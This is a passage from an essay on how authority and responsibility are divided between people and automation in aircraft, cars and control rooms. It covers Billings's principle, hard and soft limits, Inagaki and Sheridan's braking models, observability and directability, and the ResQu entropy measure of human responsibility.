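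A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead benefits from a hard limit. She can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft, and the computers will hold it near the steepest climb it can manage. With a soft limit, she has only a few seconds to judge how hard to pull. A hard limit also protects passengers from a pilot who is disoriented or has misread an instrument.

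The case for soft limits is that engineers set limits in advance, usually with an undamaged aircraft and working sensors in mind. An aircraft can often survive loads beyond its legal limit, and a pilot may reasonably prefer a damaged aircraft to a collision. Billings favored soft limits. He cited an incident in which the crew of a wide-body airliner had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid another aircraft, and several cases in which pilots had exceeded the legal limits on acceleration. Nearly all of those pilots recovered their aircraft, though with damage, and he wrote that hard limits would have made the maneuvers impossible.

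The 50-degree turn is weak evidence for Billings's view, because engineers could answer it by setting a hard limit at a steeper angle. The cases of excessive acceleration are stronger evidence, since any useful hard limit would restrict acceleration. But they include only pilots who saved an aircraft by exceeding a limit, and leave out aircraft that a hard limit might have kept out of trouble. Deciding which design is safer would require counts of both kinds of case for similar fleets. The people Billings thanked for help with his drafts included staff of Boeing and Douglas but nobody from Airbus, so the case for hard limits may have lacked an advocate.

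His guideline was less absolute than his axiom. He wrote that designers should not take away a pilot's authority to exceed normal limits "without truly compelling reasons", and he suggested soft limits as a way to improve safety while preserving that authority. The A320's off switch also leaves pilots some formal authority to exceed the limits, but almost no effective authority, because a crew could hardly find the right computers and switch them off in the few seconds before a collision.

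### When the person is too slow

A harder objection to Billings is that a machine should sometimes act without anyone's permission. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) noted that people have limited capabilities and used two driving examples to argue that whether a human should have final authority depends on the context.

In one, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. A computer watches the traffic, and if it judges the situation unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. If not, it can either sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Let d be the chance that the computer recognizes a dangerous situation, b the chance that it correctly notices that the driver is not braking, and h the chance that the driver responds to a warning by braking. Inagaki and Sheridan assumed that the computer's two judgments fail independently,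 so the chance of preventing the accident is

dbh with a warning, and db with automatic braking.

Since h cannot exceed 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents, and it prevents more whenever some drivers ignore warnings or react too late. This holds even when the computer is imperfect. But if the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one with probability f, both designs will intervene wrongly with probability fb in a safe situation where the driver is not braking. A needless warning annoys the driver and may teach her to distrust the system, whereas needless emergency braking may get her hit from behind.

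A computer that delays its judgment can gather more data and raise fewer false alarms. But a late warning leaves the driver less time to understand it and react, while automatic brakes can act without waiting for the driver.

These formulas give the chances within each kind of situation. To choose a design, one also has to know how common the situations are. Let u and s be the shares of dangerous and safe situations in which the driver is not braking, C the harm of a collision and B the harm of a needless braking. If a false warning does no harm, automatic braking is the better design when

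ud(1 − h)C > sfB.

The factor b appears on both sides and cancels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 10,000 such situations are dangerous. The computer recognizes 95 percent of them, drivers respond in time to 80 percent of warnings, and the computer mistakes 1 safe situation in 1,000 for a dangerous one. If it always detects whether the driver is braking, warnings prevent 7.6 of the 10 accidents and automatic braking prevents 9.5. Automatic braking therefore prevents 1.9 more accidents but also causes about 10 needless brakings. It is worthwhile if a collision is more than about five times as bad as a needless braking, which seems easy to accept. If the computer misjudges 1 safe situation in 100, a collision would have to be more than about 53 times as bad, and the answer is no longer obvious. The advantage of taking authority from the driver depends heavily on how rarely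 the computer misjudges safe situations.

### Stopping someone from acting

In Inagaki and Sheridan's second example, a driver is about to change lanes while a faster car is coming up from behind in the next lane. The computer infers her intention, for instance from more frequent glances in the side mirror, and then checks the traffic. It can warn her, stiffen the steering wheel so that it is harder to turn (soft protection), or ignore her steering for a while (hard protection). These options are close to those in an aircraft. In the table, a is the chance that the computer detects her intention, and w and k are the chances that she gives up the lane change after a warning or when the wheel stiffens. The letters d and f mean the same as before.

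| | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of preventing the accident when the lane change is unsafe | adw | adk | ad |
| Chance of wrongly opposing a safe lane change | af | af | af |
| What the driver can do about a wrong intervention | Ignore it | Push harder | Wait |

Hard protection is always best at preventing the accident, but the first row counts only collisions with the car behind. Inagaki and Sheridan described the harm of wrongly applied hard protection as the loss of a chance to make a proper lane change. If the driver is steering around a load that has just fallen off a truck, losing that chance could kill her. Billings's airliner crew, banking steeply to avoid another aircraft, were in a similar position. If the comparison also counted accidents that the protection causes, hard protection might no longer be best, especially in traffic where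 drivers often swerve for good reasons.

Drivers seemed to see a difference between the two examples when Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai compared the designs in a driving simulator. Drivers who disregarded the warnings still had accidents that automatic action would have prevented. They readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan conjectured that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The computer in the simulator made no errors, so the resistance cannot have been a response to its mistakes, but the experiments also could not show how drivers would treat a computer that was sometimes wrong.

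They suggested letting the driver take back authority when she needs it, as soft protection does. Although they had rejected the claim that a person must always be in command, their recommendation was close to the soft limits Billings preferred.

### Aircraft that avoid the ground by themselves

Billings expected the objection to arise in aviation. He wrote in 1991 that designers would probably give ground-proximity, traffic and wind-shear systems the ability to act on their own, and asked whether this should be allowed. The clearest case is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force has fitted to F-16 fighters since 2014. When the computer predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot.

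The Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness under high acceleration. An unconscious pilot retains formal authority but cannot exercise it, so the case against the system acting without permission is very weak in that situation. The record's implications for other aircraft are less clear. A count of saves does not include needless pull-ups or crashes that the system failed to prevent. Airliners also have two pilots, who do not normally fly violent maneuvers close to the ground.

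### Sheridan's complaint about the slogan

Thomas Sheridan, whom Billings had thanked for help with the 1991 memorandum, also criticized the phrase "human-centered automation". He thought it had become a slogan that people used in several senses, some of which conflict. Billings's own aims can conflict too. He wanted the pilot to stay in command, but he also held that the most important purpose of automation was to make aviation more error-resistant and error-tolerant. A computer that blocks a pilot's mistaken command prevents an error by overriding the pilot.

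A designer with only the phrase to go on could defend either design as human-centered. But Billings acknowledged that his attributes compete, and he offered a way to choose by writing that compromises must "err on the side of keeping the human operator in the loop". The criticism therefore damages the phrase more than it damages his memorandum. Still, his rule leads to the wrong choice in a case like the F-16's, where nobody is in the loop.

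### Replies open to Billings

Billings could accept much of this without giving up his principle. He wrote that tasks too urgent for people to perform effectively must be automated, and his definition of subordination lets a machine take command in situations defined in advance. Automatic braking fits that exception if the driver knows when it will act and can overrule it. He could add that people have already exercised their authority by defining those situations. That argument is stronger for an airline that chose the equipment than for a pilot who was assigned to the aircraft.

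He could also point out that machines acting without permission have started accidents. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes the crash of a Nord 262, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, after takeoff from Los Angeles. The aircraft had a device that detects a loss of engine power and "feathers" the propeller, turning the blades so that they cause less drag. Engineers had added it to keep a crew with a failed engine from shutting down the good one. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, and the device feathered the right propeller although that engine had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life. Both sides can cite this accident, because it started when the device acted on a false reading, as MCAS would later do on the Boeing 737 MAX, but the crew then made the error that the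 device was meant to prevent.

Warnings, which leave the decision with the crew, also have a good record. Wiener and Curry reported that collisions with terrain fell dramatically after US airliners began carrying ground-proximity warning systems in the mid-1970s. But they also described a captain who continued an approach through three such warnings, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end. In the terms of the driving model, h was high enough for warnings to save many aircraft, but not that one.

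False warnings can also cause harm, which weakens one of the assumptions behind the calculation for automatic braking. A DC-9 was accelerating for takeoff at Denver when its control column began to shake, the signal that the aircraft is about to stall. The airspeed was normal and the warning was false, but the crew could not be sure and abandoned the takeoff. The aircraft ran off the runway, with severe damage and some injuries. Wiener and Curry remarked that automating the choice would have put it in the hands of "some distant software designer".

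If a designer lets a machine take command for a few seconds, both Billings and his critics have to say who is responsible for what it does in that time. Inagaki and Sheridan wrote that it may be unwise to blame an operator who had full authority but almost no time to use it. Billings's conditional supports a similar conclusion, that pilots who have lost the authority to command an operation cannot fairly be held responsible for it. But 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, with no exception for the seconds when a computer has overruled the pilot.

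## How the principle was restated for people and machines working as one system

The regulation can make the pilot answerable because it treats the pilot and the computer as separate. Cognitive systems engineering treats them as one system and judges it by its combined performance, which makes Billings's principle harder to state. If a captain and an autopilot hold an altitude together, it may be unclear which of them has the authority to do so, although only the captain will have to explain what happened if the plane crashes.

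Later writers mostly approached this difficulty indirectly, by asking how much of the machine's work a person can see and how much she can change while it is happening. Few of them were writing about blame, but their requirements also describe effective authority within a joint system.

### What Hollnagel contributed

Hollnagel did much to establish the joint system as the object of study, but as far as the texts show, the principle about responsibility and authority came from Woods and Billings.

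*Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems* (Hollnagel and Lind, 1982) describes control as an interaction among three systems. System A is the process, for example a chemical plant. System B is everything in the surroundings that can disturb it. System C is the controller, which reads A's outputs and adjusts A's inputs to reach a goal despite the disturbances. Hollnagel and Lind wanted this description to hold whether C was a person, a computer, or a combination in which the two "share the decision-making responsibility".

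Hollnagel and Lind evidently used "responsibility" to mean the job of deciding. An operator and a computer can share that job, with the computer regulating the temperature and the operator choosing when to shut the plant down, but only the operator will have to account for an explosion. Hollnagel and Lind wrote that sharing responsibility raised philosophical problems, and they went on to discuss one of them, self-reference, which is a system's use of a model of itself in dealing with other systems. They did not discuss blame or argue that whoever answers for a plant must have authority over it. Their diagram shows a single controller, C, with a single goal, so a plant whose operator can overrule the computer looks the same as one whose operator cannot, as long as both plants stay within limits.

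Hollnagel and Lind's paper is more useful on what operators need to know. A typical power plant had several hundred valves, pumps and tanks, and its operator had to diagnose faults from thousands of individual alarms. They compared the plant to a mechanical watch. Someone who only wants to know the time can think of the watch as a timekeeper, but someone repairing it also has to understand what the wheel train does and how the parts move. Control rooms displayed information about the parts, and the operator had to infer the rest, which Hollnagel and Lind describe as often impossible in an emergency. They propose a computer that presents the plant at several levels, from its components up to its purposes.

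Hollnagel and Lind also thought that a machine needs an "image" of its user. A guitar is built on the assumption that the player has five fingers on each hand, and a traffic light on the assumption that drivers can tell colors apart and follow a rule. For very complex processes, they wanted machines designed for an operator who plans and reconsiders. They argued that designers who treat the operator as a mechanism contradict themselves, because if she were one, the designers could automate her work and would not need her. This argument overlooks other reasons to employ her. She might be cheaper than a machine, or the law might require somebody to answer for the plant. An operator employed mainly to answer for the plant might have hardly any authority over it.

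Hollnagel and Woods later developed the idea of the joint system in two books. *Joint Cognitive Systems* (Hollnagel and Woods, 2005) has chapters on complexity, the use of artefacts, control and time, but no chapter title mentions authority or responsibility. The companion volume (Woods and Hollnagel, 2006) includes generic requirements for designing joint systems and a part headed "Design Responsibility", which seems to refer to the duties of designers more than the authority of operators. Headings are weak evidence, since either book could state the principle in a chapter about something else, and Woods may well have repeated his views in them. But the headings give no reason to treat the principle as Hollnagel's own.

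### Seeing what the machine is doing

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two properties that designers should build into automation from the start. Observability means people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, relative to the state of the process. Directability means they can redirect it fluently when they recognize a need to intervene. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, included versions of both in a longer list drawn from what people need to work together.

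Ice on an aircraft's wings shows why observability matters. If the ice reduces lift more on one side, the aircraft tends to roll, and the autopilot moves the controls to keep it level. The crew may notice nothing, because the aircraft still flies straight. Eventually the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and the crew has to take over late and unprepared, perhaps with a lurch as control passes to them. According to Klein and colleagues, this general problem had played a part in several aviation incidents and accidents. The captain had the formal authority to switch off the autopilot at any moment while the ice was building up, but she had no reason to do so if she hadn't noticed the problem.

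More instruments do not necessarily help. The crew of the China Airlines 747 that Billings described missed the instruments showing that the autopilot was near its limits. Klein and colleagues therefore wanted automation to help direct people's attention, as coworkers do for one another. At an army exercise they observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell from the display whether one of his staff had seen the event, so he called him to make sure.

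Engineers usually deal with this by adding an alarm that sounds when some quantity crosses a threshold. According to the 2004 paper, a rigid threshold will typically trigger the alarm too early or too late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an alarm sounds when the autopilot has used 80 percent of its available correction. If the ice adds 2 percentage points a minute, the crew has 10 minutes to respond, but if it adds 30 a minute, they have 40 seconds. Lowering the threshold to 20 percent gives them 2 minutes and 40 seconds when ice forms fast. When it forms slowly, the alarm sounds 40 minutes before the autopilot reaches its limit, and crews who often hear such early alarms may learn to ignore them. An alarm based on the time remaining would do better, though it would still have to distinguish a lasting trend from a passing gust.

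People also need to know what the machine will do next. Klein and colleagues cited earlier findings that flight management systems, the computers at the highest level of an airliner's automation, often confused pilots about what they were doing, why, and what they would do next. They argued that machines should make their targets, limits and upcoming actions obvious, and rejected the advice that good automation should be barely noticeable.

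### Redirecting the machine

An off switch only lets people decide whether a machine runs, and they usually need more control than that. The circuit engineer with five unconnected wires had only that all-or-nothing choice. A directable program would let him keep most of the layout, move one component and have the program continue from there.

Klein and colleagues described a technique in which people set explicit policies that limit what an automated agent may do, and can change them while the agent is running without rewriting its code. For example, a plant operator who distrusts a flow sensor might forbid the controller to open a certain valve more than halfway until someone has replaced the sensor. The limit reflects how far she trusts the controller in this situation, and she keeps its help with everything else.

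She can only do this if she already suspects the sensor, so directability depends on observability. It also takes time, which a driver about to hit the car ahead does not have. And a policy is a kind of procedure, so it is brittle in the same way. A limit that was sensible when the operator set it at midnight may be dangerous at three in the morning, when the valve must be fully open and the next shift does not know why it will not move.

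Observability without directability can leave an operator worse off. If she sees the controller emptying the wrong tank but cannot stop it, the accident still happens, and she can no longer claim she did not know.

Even together, the two properties do not guarantee an escape from the double bind. They would help the physician using the diagnostic program, much as a good critique would, but they would not change the penalties she faces for mistakes. If her hospital punishes mistaken overrides far more harshly than mistaken acceptances, accepting a diagnosis she doubts may still be the best choice for her own interests.

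*Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, relates human control to ability as well as to authority and responsibility. A captain whose manual skills have decayed in the way Bainbridge described may see exactly what the autopilot is doing and still fly badly when she takes over.

### Adjusting to one another

People who work together also adjust to each other. According to Klein and colleagues, they enter into a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work toward shared goals and repair misunderstandings. Each may have to relax a short-term goal of their own, and anyone who drops out has to tell the others. A driver rushing someone to the hospital might turn on her hazard lights to warn other drivers that she is less predictable than usual.

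A machine that kept its side of such an agreement would notify its partners when it was failing, not just display its status. It would need a model of what they were doing and whether they were in difficulty, and it would have to pick up signals such as a long pause. If circumstances changed, it would help renegotiate the goals. Conventional planning software takes a set of goals and returns a complete plan, whereas the 2004 paper calls for planning in which every step stays open to negotiation. Suppose a crew wants to fly around a storm while the flight computer is minimizing fuel. A collaborative planner might show that the detour would use most of the fuel reserve, suggest a shorter one, and help the crew divert to another airport if they prefer that.

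This adjustment takes time for explanations and questions, and limiting the effort spent on coordination is the last of the ten challenges. A machine that keeps changing to suit its operator's habits can also become less predictable, which may make her hesitate to adapt her own behavior to it.

Klein and colleagues said that people working together must be "mutually directable", but in their challenge for human-machine teams they asked only that the machines be directable. Their reason was the danger of complex agents that people cannot see into or steer. Responsibility is another reason, because if the flight computer could redirect the captain as freely as she could redirect it, she would answer for things she had done on its orders. Partners can adjust to each other without equal authority, and they probably should not have equal authority when only one of them answers for the outcome.

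The ten challenges are proposals based on studies of teamwork and their authors' experience. The paper does not test whether machines that meet them prevent accidents, or whether practitioners who work with such machines avoid blame.

### Literal-minded machines

Klein and colleagues thought machines might one day join a team as a young child or a novice can, with a "brittle and literal-minded interpretation of language and events". Machines have since become far better at language, so that part of the judgement is dated. The worry about events is harder to dismiss, because a literal-minded machine does the right thing for the world its model describes, even when the actual world is different.

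This can happen even when every part of the program works correctly. Hollnagel and Lind pointed out that any controller, human or machine, needs a model of its surroundings to predict and plan. If the model is wrong, a controller that follows it perfectly will do the wrong thing.

A formal description of a machine makes the mechanism clearer. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, used the standard definition of a finite automaton, which in slightly simpler notation is

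A = (I, O, S, λ, δ).

I is the set of inputs the machine can recognize, O the set of outputs, and S the set of its internal states. The rule λ gives the next state for each combination of state and input, and δ gives the next output. If a person supplies an input for which the rules are undefined, the machine does nothing or goes to a default state. If it misreads the input, it may enter a state that nobody anticipated.

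The same reasoning applies to inputs from sensors. A simplified version of the device that feathered the wrong propeller on the Nord 262 has two inputs, "power" and "no power", and two states, "normal" and "feathered". When it is in the normal state and receives "no power", λ sends it to the feathered state and δ turns the blades. This is correct if the engine has failed. But when the hose broke, the device received "no power" although the engine was running well, and no rule could deal with the broken hose because no input in I represents one. A pilot might have noticed that the engine still sounded normal.

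The definition also implies a limit on directability, because people can redirect a machine only with inputs that its designers have provided. A wide range of commands gives people more options, but if a situation arises that the designers did not foresee, the command needed may not exist.

Delegation gives errors in a machine's model of the situation more time to do harm. Suppose the model goes wrong at 1 step in 1,000 and stays wrong until a person checks it, which always reveals the error. If she checks after every step, the machine takes at most one wrong step before she finds out. If she delegates 200 steps and checks at the end, the chance that the model has gone wrong by then is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. When it has, the machine has taken an average of about 100 steps on a false basis. The model goes wrong no more often than before, but its errors last longer. Checking after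 every step would avoid this, but it would require constant monitoring, which people do badly.

### Delegating authority but keeping responsibility

Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State, argued at the AIAA AVIATION Forum 2026 that a person can delegate authority to automation and later revoke it, but "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome" (Aerospace America, 2026). She pointed out that the federal regulation 14 CFR 91.3 makes even a remote pilot answerable, however much of the flying the automation does.

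A remote pilot cannot feel the aircraft shake or look out at the wing, so she receives only the information its designers chose to transmit. If the radio link fails, she can neither observe nor redirect the aircraft, and she cannot use her right to revoke the automation's authority until the link returns.

Delegating to a machine also differs from delegating to a colleague. When a captain lets the first officer fly the approach, the captain still answers for the flight, but the first officer has to answer for his flying too, so he has his own reasons to speak up if something looks wrong. An autopilot can be given authority but can't be held responsible, so delegating to it doesn't give the captain a second person with a stake in the outcome.

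According to the magazine's report, Pritchett favors "shared responsibility" between people and automation. Since she holds that responsibility cannot be delegated, the phrase presumably means sharing the work, as it did for Hollnagel and Lind. She complained that current designs let automation act freely and give the person the monitoring job that Bainbridge had called impossible. She said most automation cannot recognize its own limits and ask for help. She cited a 1951 National Research Council report for the finding that people are poor monitors. This is apparently the Paul Fitts report that Hollnagel and Dekker blame for the habit of treating people as unreliable machines.

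Pritchett, who has also studied such mismatches in simulations, rejected the idea that frequent "pilot error" shows a need for more autonomy. She said that something technical malfunctions on roughly 20 percent of normal commercial flights, and that pilots usually deal with it quietly. In just over half of accidents, pilots do not resolve a technical failure, but accident statistics leave out the times they do. Her figures support Billings's argument that somebody has to cope when equipment fails. They don't show how many of the flights with malfunctions would have ended badly without a pilot, since many of the malfunctions may have been minor.

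Her remedies resemble the 2004 challenges. She wants automation that shows what it is doing and why, asks for help as it nears its limits, adapts to changing conditions, and explains its strategy in terms a busy pilot can grasp. A literal-minded machine will have trouble asking for help, because it can report only the limits its designers thought of. The propeller device on the Nord 262 had no indication that it was near a limit.

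Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, start from the same weakness in monitoring but propose a different remedy. They argue that oversight by detecting errors afterwards fails when a system is highly reliable, because people become complacent and less vigilant. They ask instead where human authority must be built into the structure of the work. A designer following this approach would reserve certain decisions for people, which avoids relying on a person to notice when to revoke the machine's authority. The approach would not suit automatic emergency braking, where the person is too slow to decide.

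### What design cannot remove

Hollnagel and Dekker give reasons to doubt that better design will be enough. They apply Bainbridge's sense of "irony", a solution that makes its problem worse, to training, procedures, design and automation. Designers and managers plan for work as they imagine it, but actual work always differs, and practitioners vary what they do to make up the difference. Attempts to suppress this variation can make the difference larger.

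One of their examples, from a 1996 study by Cook and Woods, concerns a new monitor for patients on cardiopulmonary bypass. Before each operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label every channel, zero the sensors and move the right channels to a particular window. Only then could the anesthesia team follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the monitor never produced it without this preparation. The people using the machine largely created the observability in that operating room. If a technician had mislabeled a channel and harmed a patient, he would presumably have had to answer for a procedure that the designers had not provided.

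Hollnagel and Dekker also describe a "Worker-as-Imagined", who complies most of the time and is creative when necessary, though this creativity barely has a formal role in design. They cite evidence that departing from a procedure can be safer than following it, particularly in unusual situations. Such a worker has a duty to improvise but no formal authority to do so, which is very close to a double bind. But Hollnagel and Dekker are writing about variation in human work and make no argument about who can bear responsibility.

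Pritchett's claim that the human cannot delegate responsibility suggests a limit that no designer can remove. A machine can generate an account of what it did, but punishing it makes little sense, because the loss from scrapping it falls mainly on its owners. If only people can be answerable, then every function a machine carries out creates a mismatch between authority and responsibility.

This objection rules out sharing responsibility with the machine, but it doesn't make the double bind unavoidable. A mismatch between responsibility and authority can be harmless, as it is for a head of surgery who can step in when her juniors operate. Lawmakers could also make the manufacturer, rather than the pilot, responsible for the seconds in which a flight computer overrules the pilot, without holding the computer itself responsible.

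The restatement therefore changes Billings's principle very little. He already thought that command required involvement and information, and the later requirements specify how a machine must be designed for a person to have both. However, satisfying the principle now takes more than a regulator granting formal authority in a sentence. Designers have to make the machine observable and directable, and employers have to give people the practice and the protection from unfair penalties that let them use their authority. Effective authority also becomes a matter of degree. A captain who can watch the autopilot's corrections growing for ten minutes has more of it than one who hears an alarm forty seconds before the limit, although 14 CFR 91.3 gives them the same formal authority.

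## Formal measures of the gap between responsibility and authority

If effective authority comes in degrees, a designer might want to measure which of two cockpits gives the captain more. Engineers have developed two measures that approximate effective authority. One counts the functions that a machine performs but a person is responsible for. The other estimates how much of the outcome the person determines.

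### Counting mismatches

Designers usually ask only whether a machine can carry out a function in the conditions they expect. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, consider this a lower standard than the one people apply to human colleagues, who must also answer for the result. They define "authority" as the assignment to carry out a function, and "responsibility" as being organizationally and legally accountable for its outcome. By this definition, an autopilot holding an altitude has authority over the altitude, even if the captain may switch the autopilot off at any moment.

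According to Feigh and Pritchett, people remain responsible for what automation does unless someone has proved it safe in all foreseeable conditions. They apply Woods's term "double bind" to this arrangement, although on its own it is only a mismatch between responsibility and authority. It becomes a double bind when the person cannot check the automation, because others will see any misplaced trust as her error even though it began with the allocation of functions.

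Feigh and Pritchett set five requirements for dividing work. Each person or machine must be able to perform every function it receives, and to perform all of them together under realistic conditions. The coordination between them must be manageable, and the division must suit the changing pace of the work. Designers should also choose the division deliberately, before they build the technology. Feigh and Pritchett also warn that a "level of automation" can hide who actually decides. A busy pilot may obey a system that only gives advice, while another may constantly override a highly automated one.

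*Measuring human-automation function allocation* (Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, 2014) proposes metrics for eight problems with function allocation, including workload, interruptions and mismatches between responsibility and authority. It demonstrates the metrics on a computer simulation of an airliner's descent. *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, an earlier Georgia Tech report to NASA by Johnson, describes in detail a simulation with the same eight metrics.

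To count mismatches, an analyst lists the functions and labels each with the agent that carries it out and the agent responsible for its outcome. A function is mismatched if the automation carries it out and the pilot is responsible. Each mismatch creates monitoring work for the pilot. For instance, if the automation keeps track of the aircraft's progress between waypoints, the model moves that task from the pilot to the automation and adds a new action for the pilot, monitoring the waypoint progress. A second measure is the number of monitoring actions in a simulated flight and the total time they take.

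### What the simulated flights showed

Johnson compared four ways of dividing the work during arrival and approach in four scenarios: an ordinary descent, a late descent, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. The pilot was also a computer model, with three styles of working that differed mainly in the amount of monitoring. In the tailwind scenario, the pilot checked the flight path every 15 seconds in the most careful style, or every 2 seconds once the aircraft was more than 50 feet off, and once a minute in the middle style. The averages below come from flights in which the pilot could handle up to 50 actions at once, so in practice it was never overloaded.

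| Division of work | Who manages the flight path | Pilot's actions per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | Automation does almost everything; the pilot monitors and confirms air traffic instructions | 543 |
| Mostly automated | The flight computer keeps the autopilot's targets up to date | 544 |
| Mixed | Automation manages the lateral path and the pilot the vertical | 902 |
| Mostly manual | The pilot works out the autopilot's targets | 773 |

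Johnson expected the highly automated cockpit to have the most mismatches and the most monitoring, and both to decrease as the pilot did more. Monitoring did dominate the pilot's work in the two most automated cockpits. In the other two, she also spent substantial effort on flying tasks and operating the automation.

The pilot had about 40 percent fewer actions in the highly automated cockpit than in the mixed one, but those actions took only about 33 percent less time in total, because monitoring actions tended to last longer. The difference in actions between the highly automated and mostly manual cockpits was not statistically significant. Johnson concluded that automation had changed the nature of the work without reducing the total, but this is too strong, because the averages still differ by 30 percent and much of the variation that hides the difference probably comes from the three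 pilot styles the modelers chose.

Giving the pilot control of the vertical path in the mixed cockpit removes mismatches, because she carries out more of what she answers for, but it also gives her two-thirds more to do than in the highly automated cockpit. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh warned that their metrics may conflict in this way and that designers need to look at them together.

Johnson also simulated flights in which the pilot could handle only three or seven actions at once. At that limit, the pilot postponed the lowest-priority action, which was usually monitoring. Monitoring therefore fell in every cockpit, and it fell most where automation did the most. The modelers set those priorities, so the result does not show what real pilots would neglect. But it illustrates Feigh and Pritchett's concern that people with competing tasks may not monitor as diligently as the design requires.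 The pilot could be responsible for an autopilot that nobody is monitoring during the busiest minutes.

The count has limits even as a description of a design. It gives a trivial function the same weight as control of airspeed near the ground, and an analyst who splits one mismatched function into two raises the total without changing the aircraft. The count is also the same whether an autopilot displays its corrections for ice or hides them, although the captain has far more effective authority when they are displayed. It doesn't include penalties, so a double bind adds no more to the total than a harmless mismatch.

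### A person's share of the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure causal responsibility instead. They start from the gap between a person's duties and her actual influence on what happens. Citing Woods, they list the double bind as one cause of this gap. Another is a machine too opaque to control, even for someone with the authority to do so. The third is chance, since an operator may have full authority to override the machine but rarely be in a position to change the result.

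Their measure uses entropy, a number that expresses how uncertain someone is about an outcome before learning it. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question settles a toss between two equally likely results. A coin that lands heads 95 percent of the time has an entropy of only about 0.29 bits, since anyone who guesses heads will nearly always be right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. In general, for an outcome Z whose possible values z have probabilities p(z),

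H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

The conditional entropy H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains once someone knows Y. Douer and Meyer define the human share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

Z is the action that the person and the machine take together. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's readings of its surroundings, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The model assumes that the person is the only source of uncertainty inside the system, so it attributes to the person all the uncertainty in Z that the machine's variables don't explain.

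If the machine gives a single recommendation Y and the person's choice X settles what happens, the formula reduces to

Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = (H(X, Y) − H(Y)) / H(X),

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two together. Two later papers that use the model print H(X) instead of H(Y) in the last numerator, apparently by mistake.

Suppose a diagnostic program recommends a drug for half of all patients and no drug for the other half, and the physician follows it 95 percent of the time in both cases. She then also prescribes the drug to half of her patients, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is that of the 95-percent coin:

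H(X | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29.

Her share is therefore about 0.29. The other form of the formula gives the same answer. The four combinations of recommendation and choice have probabilities of 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025, so their joint entropy is about 1.29 bits. Subtracting the program's 1 bit leaves 0.29.

| How often she follows the program | Her share |
|---|---|
| Always | 0 |
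| 99% | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Never (she always does the opposite) | 0 |

This agrees with Douer and Meyer's definition, under which the share is 0 only when the machine's part completely determines the outcome, and 1 only when the outcome is independent of it. If she overrides 5 recommendations in 100, her share is 29 percent rather than 5 percent. A physician who contradicts the program every time has a share of 0, because anyone who knew its recommendation could predict her choice.

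### Full authority and almost no influence

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the decision to engage to an operator. They assumed that the operator has some information of her own, knows how accurate the machine is, and combines her information with its classification optimally. They could then calculate her share of the responsibility from her sensitivity and the machine's, meaning how well each can tell targets from other objects.

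The operator's share of responsibility fell below 20 percent when the machine was more than twice as sensitive as she was, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as sensitive. She made the final decision on every engagement, but the machine's classifications almost entirely determined what she did. Her share rose if she and the machine's designers disagreed strongly about how bad each kind of error was, because advice that reflects someone else's priorities is less useful to her. With a machine three times as sensitive as she was, this disagreement raised her share from less than 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent.

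Douer and Meyer also found that the operator's share of responsibility was the same whether the weapon needed her approval to fire or fired unless she stopped it. They acknowledge that the model ignores time. This omission is serious here because an operator who has two seconds to stop an attack has much less effective authority than one who must approve it before it can happen.

### A control room in a dairy

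*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli dairy with 30 milk containers. When a sensor signals that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, an electrical fault makes a sensor report a container as empty when it still holds milk. If the operator flushes that container, he ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. He can instead leave the control room for about 15 minutes, climb the container and look inside, but if the alert was true, the delay costs 750 shekels.

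Each container normally empties about five times a day, so only about 1 alert in 3,900 is false. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a container was empty with 90 percent accuracy. The sensor is so reliable, however, that when an operator believes there is still milk after an alert, the container is empty 99.8 percent of the time. In that case, inspecting costs 748 shekels on average and complying costs 11. By the same reasoning as the threshold for overriding a machine adviser, the operator should inspect only if the chance of a false alert is above 13 percent, and it is about 0.2 percent.

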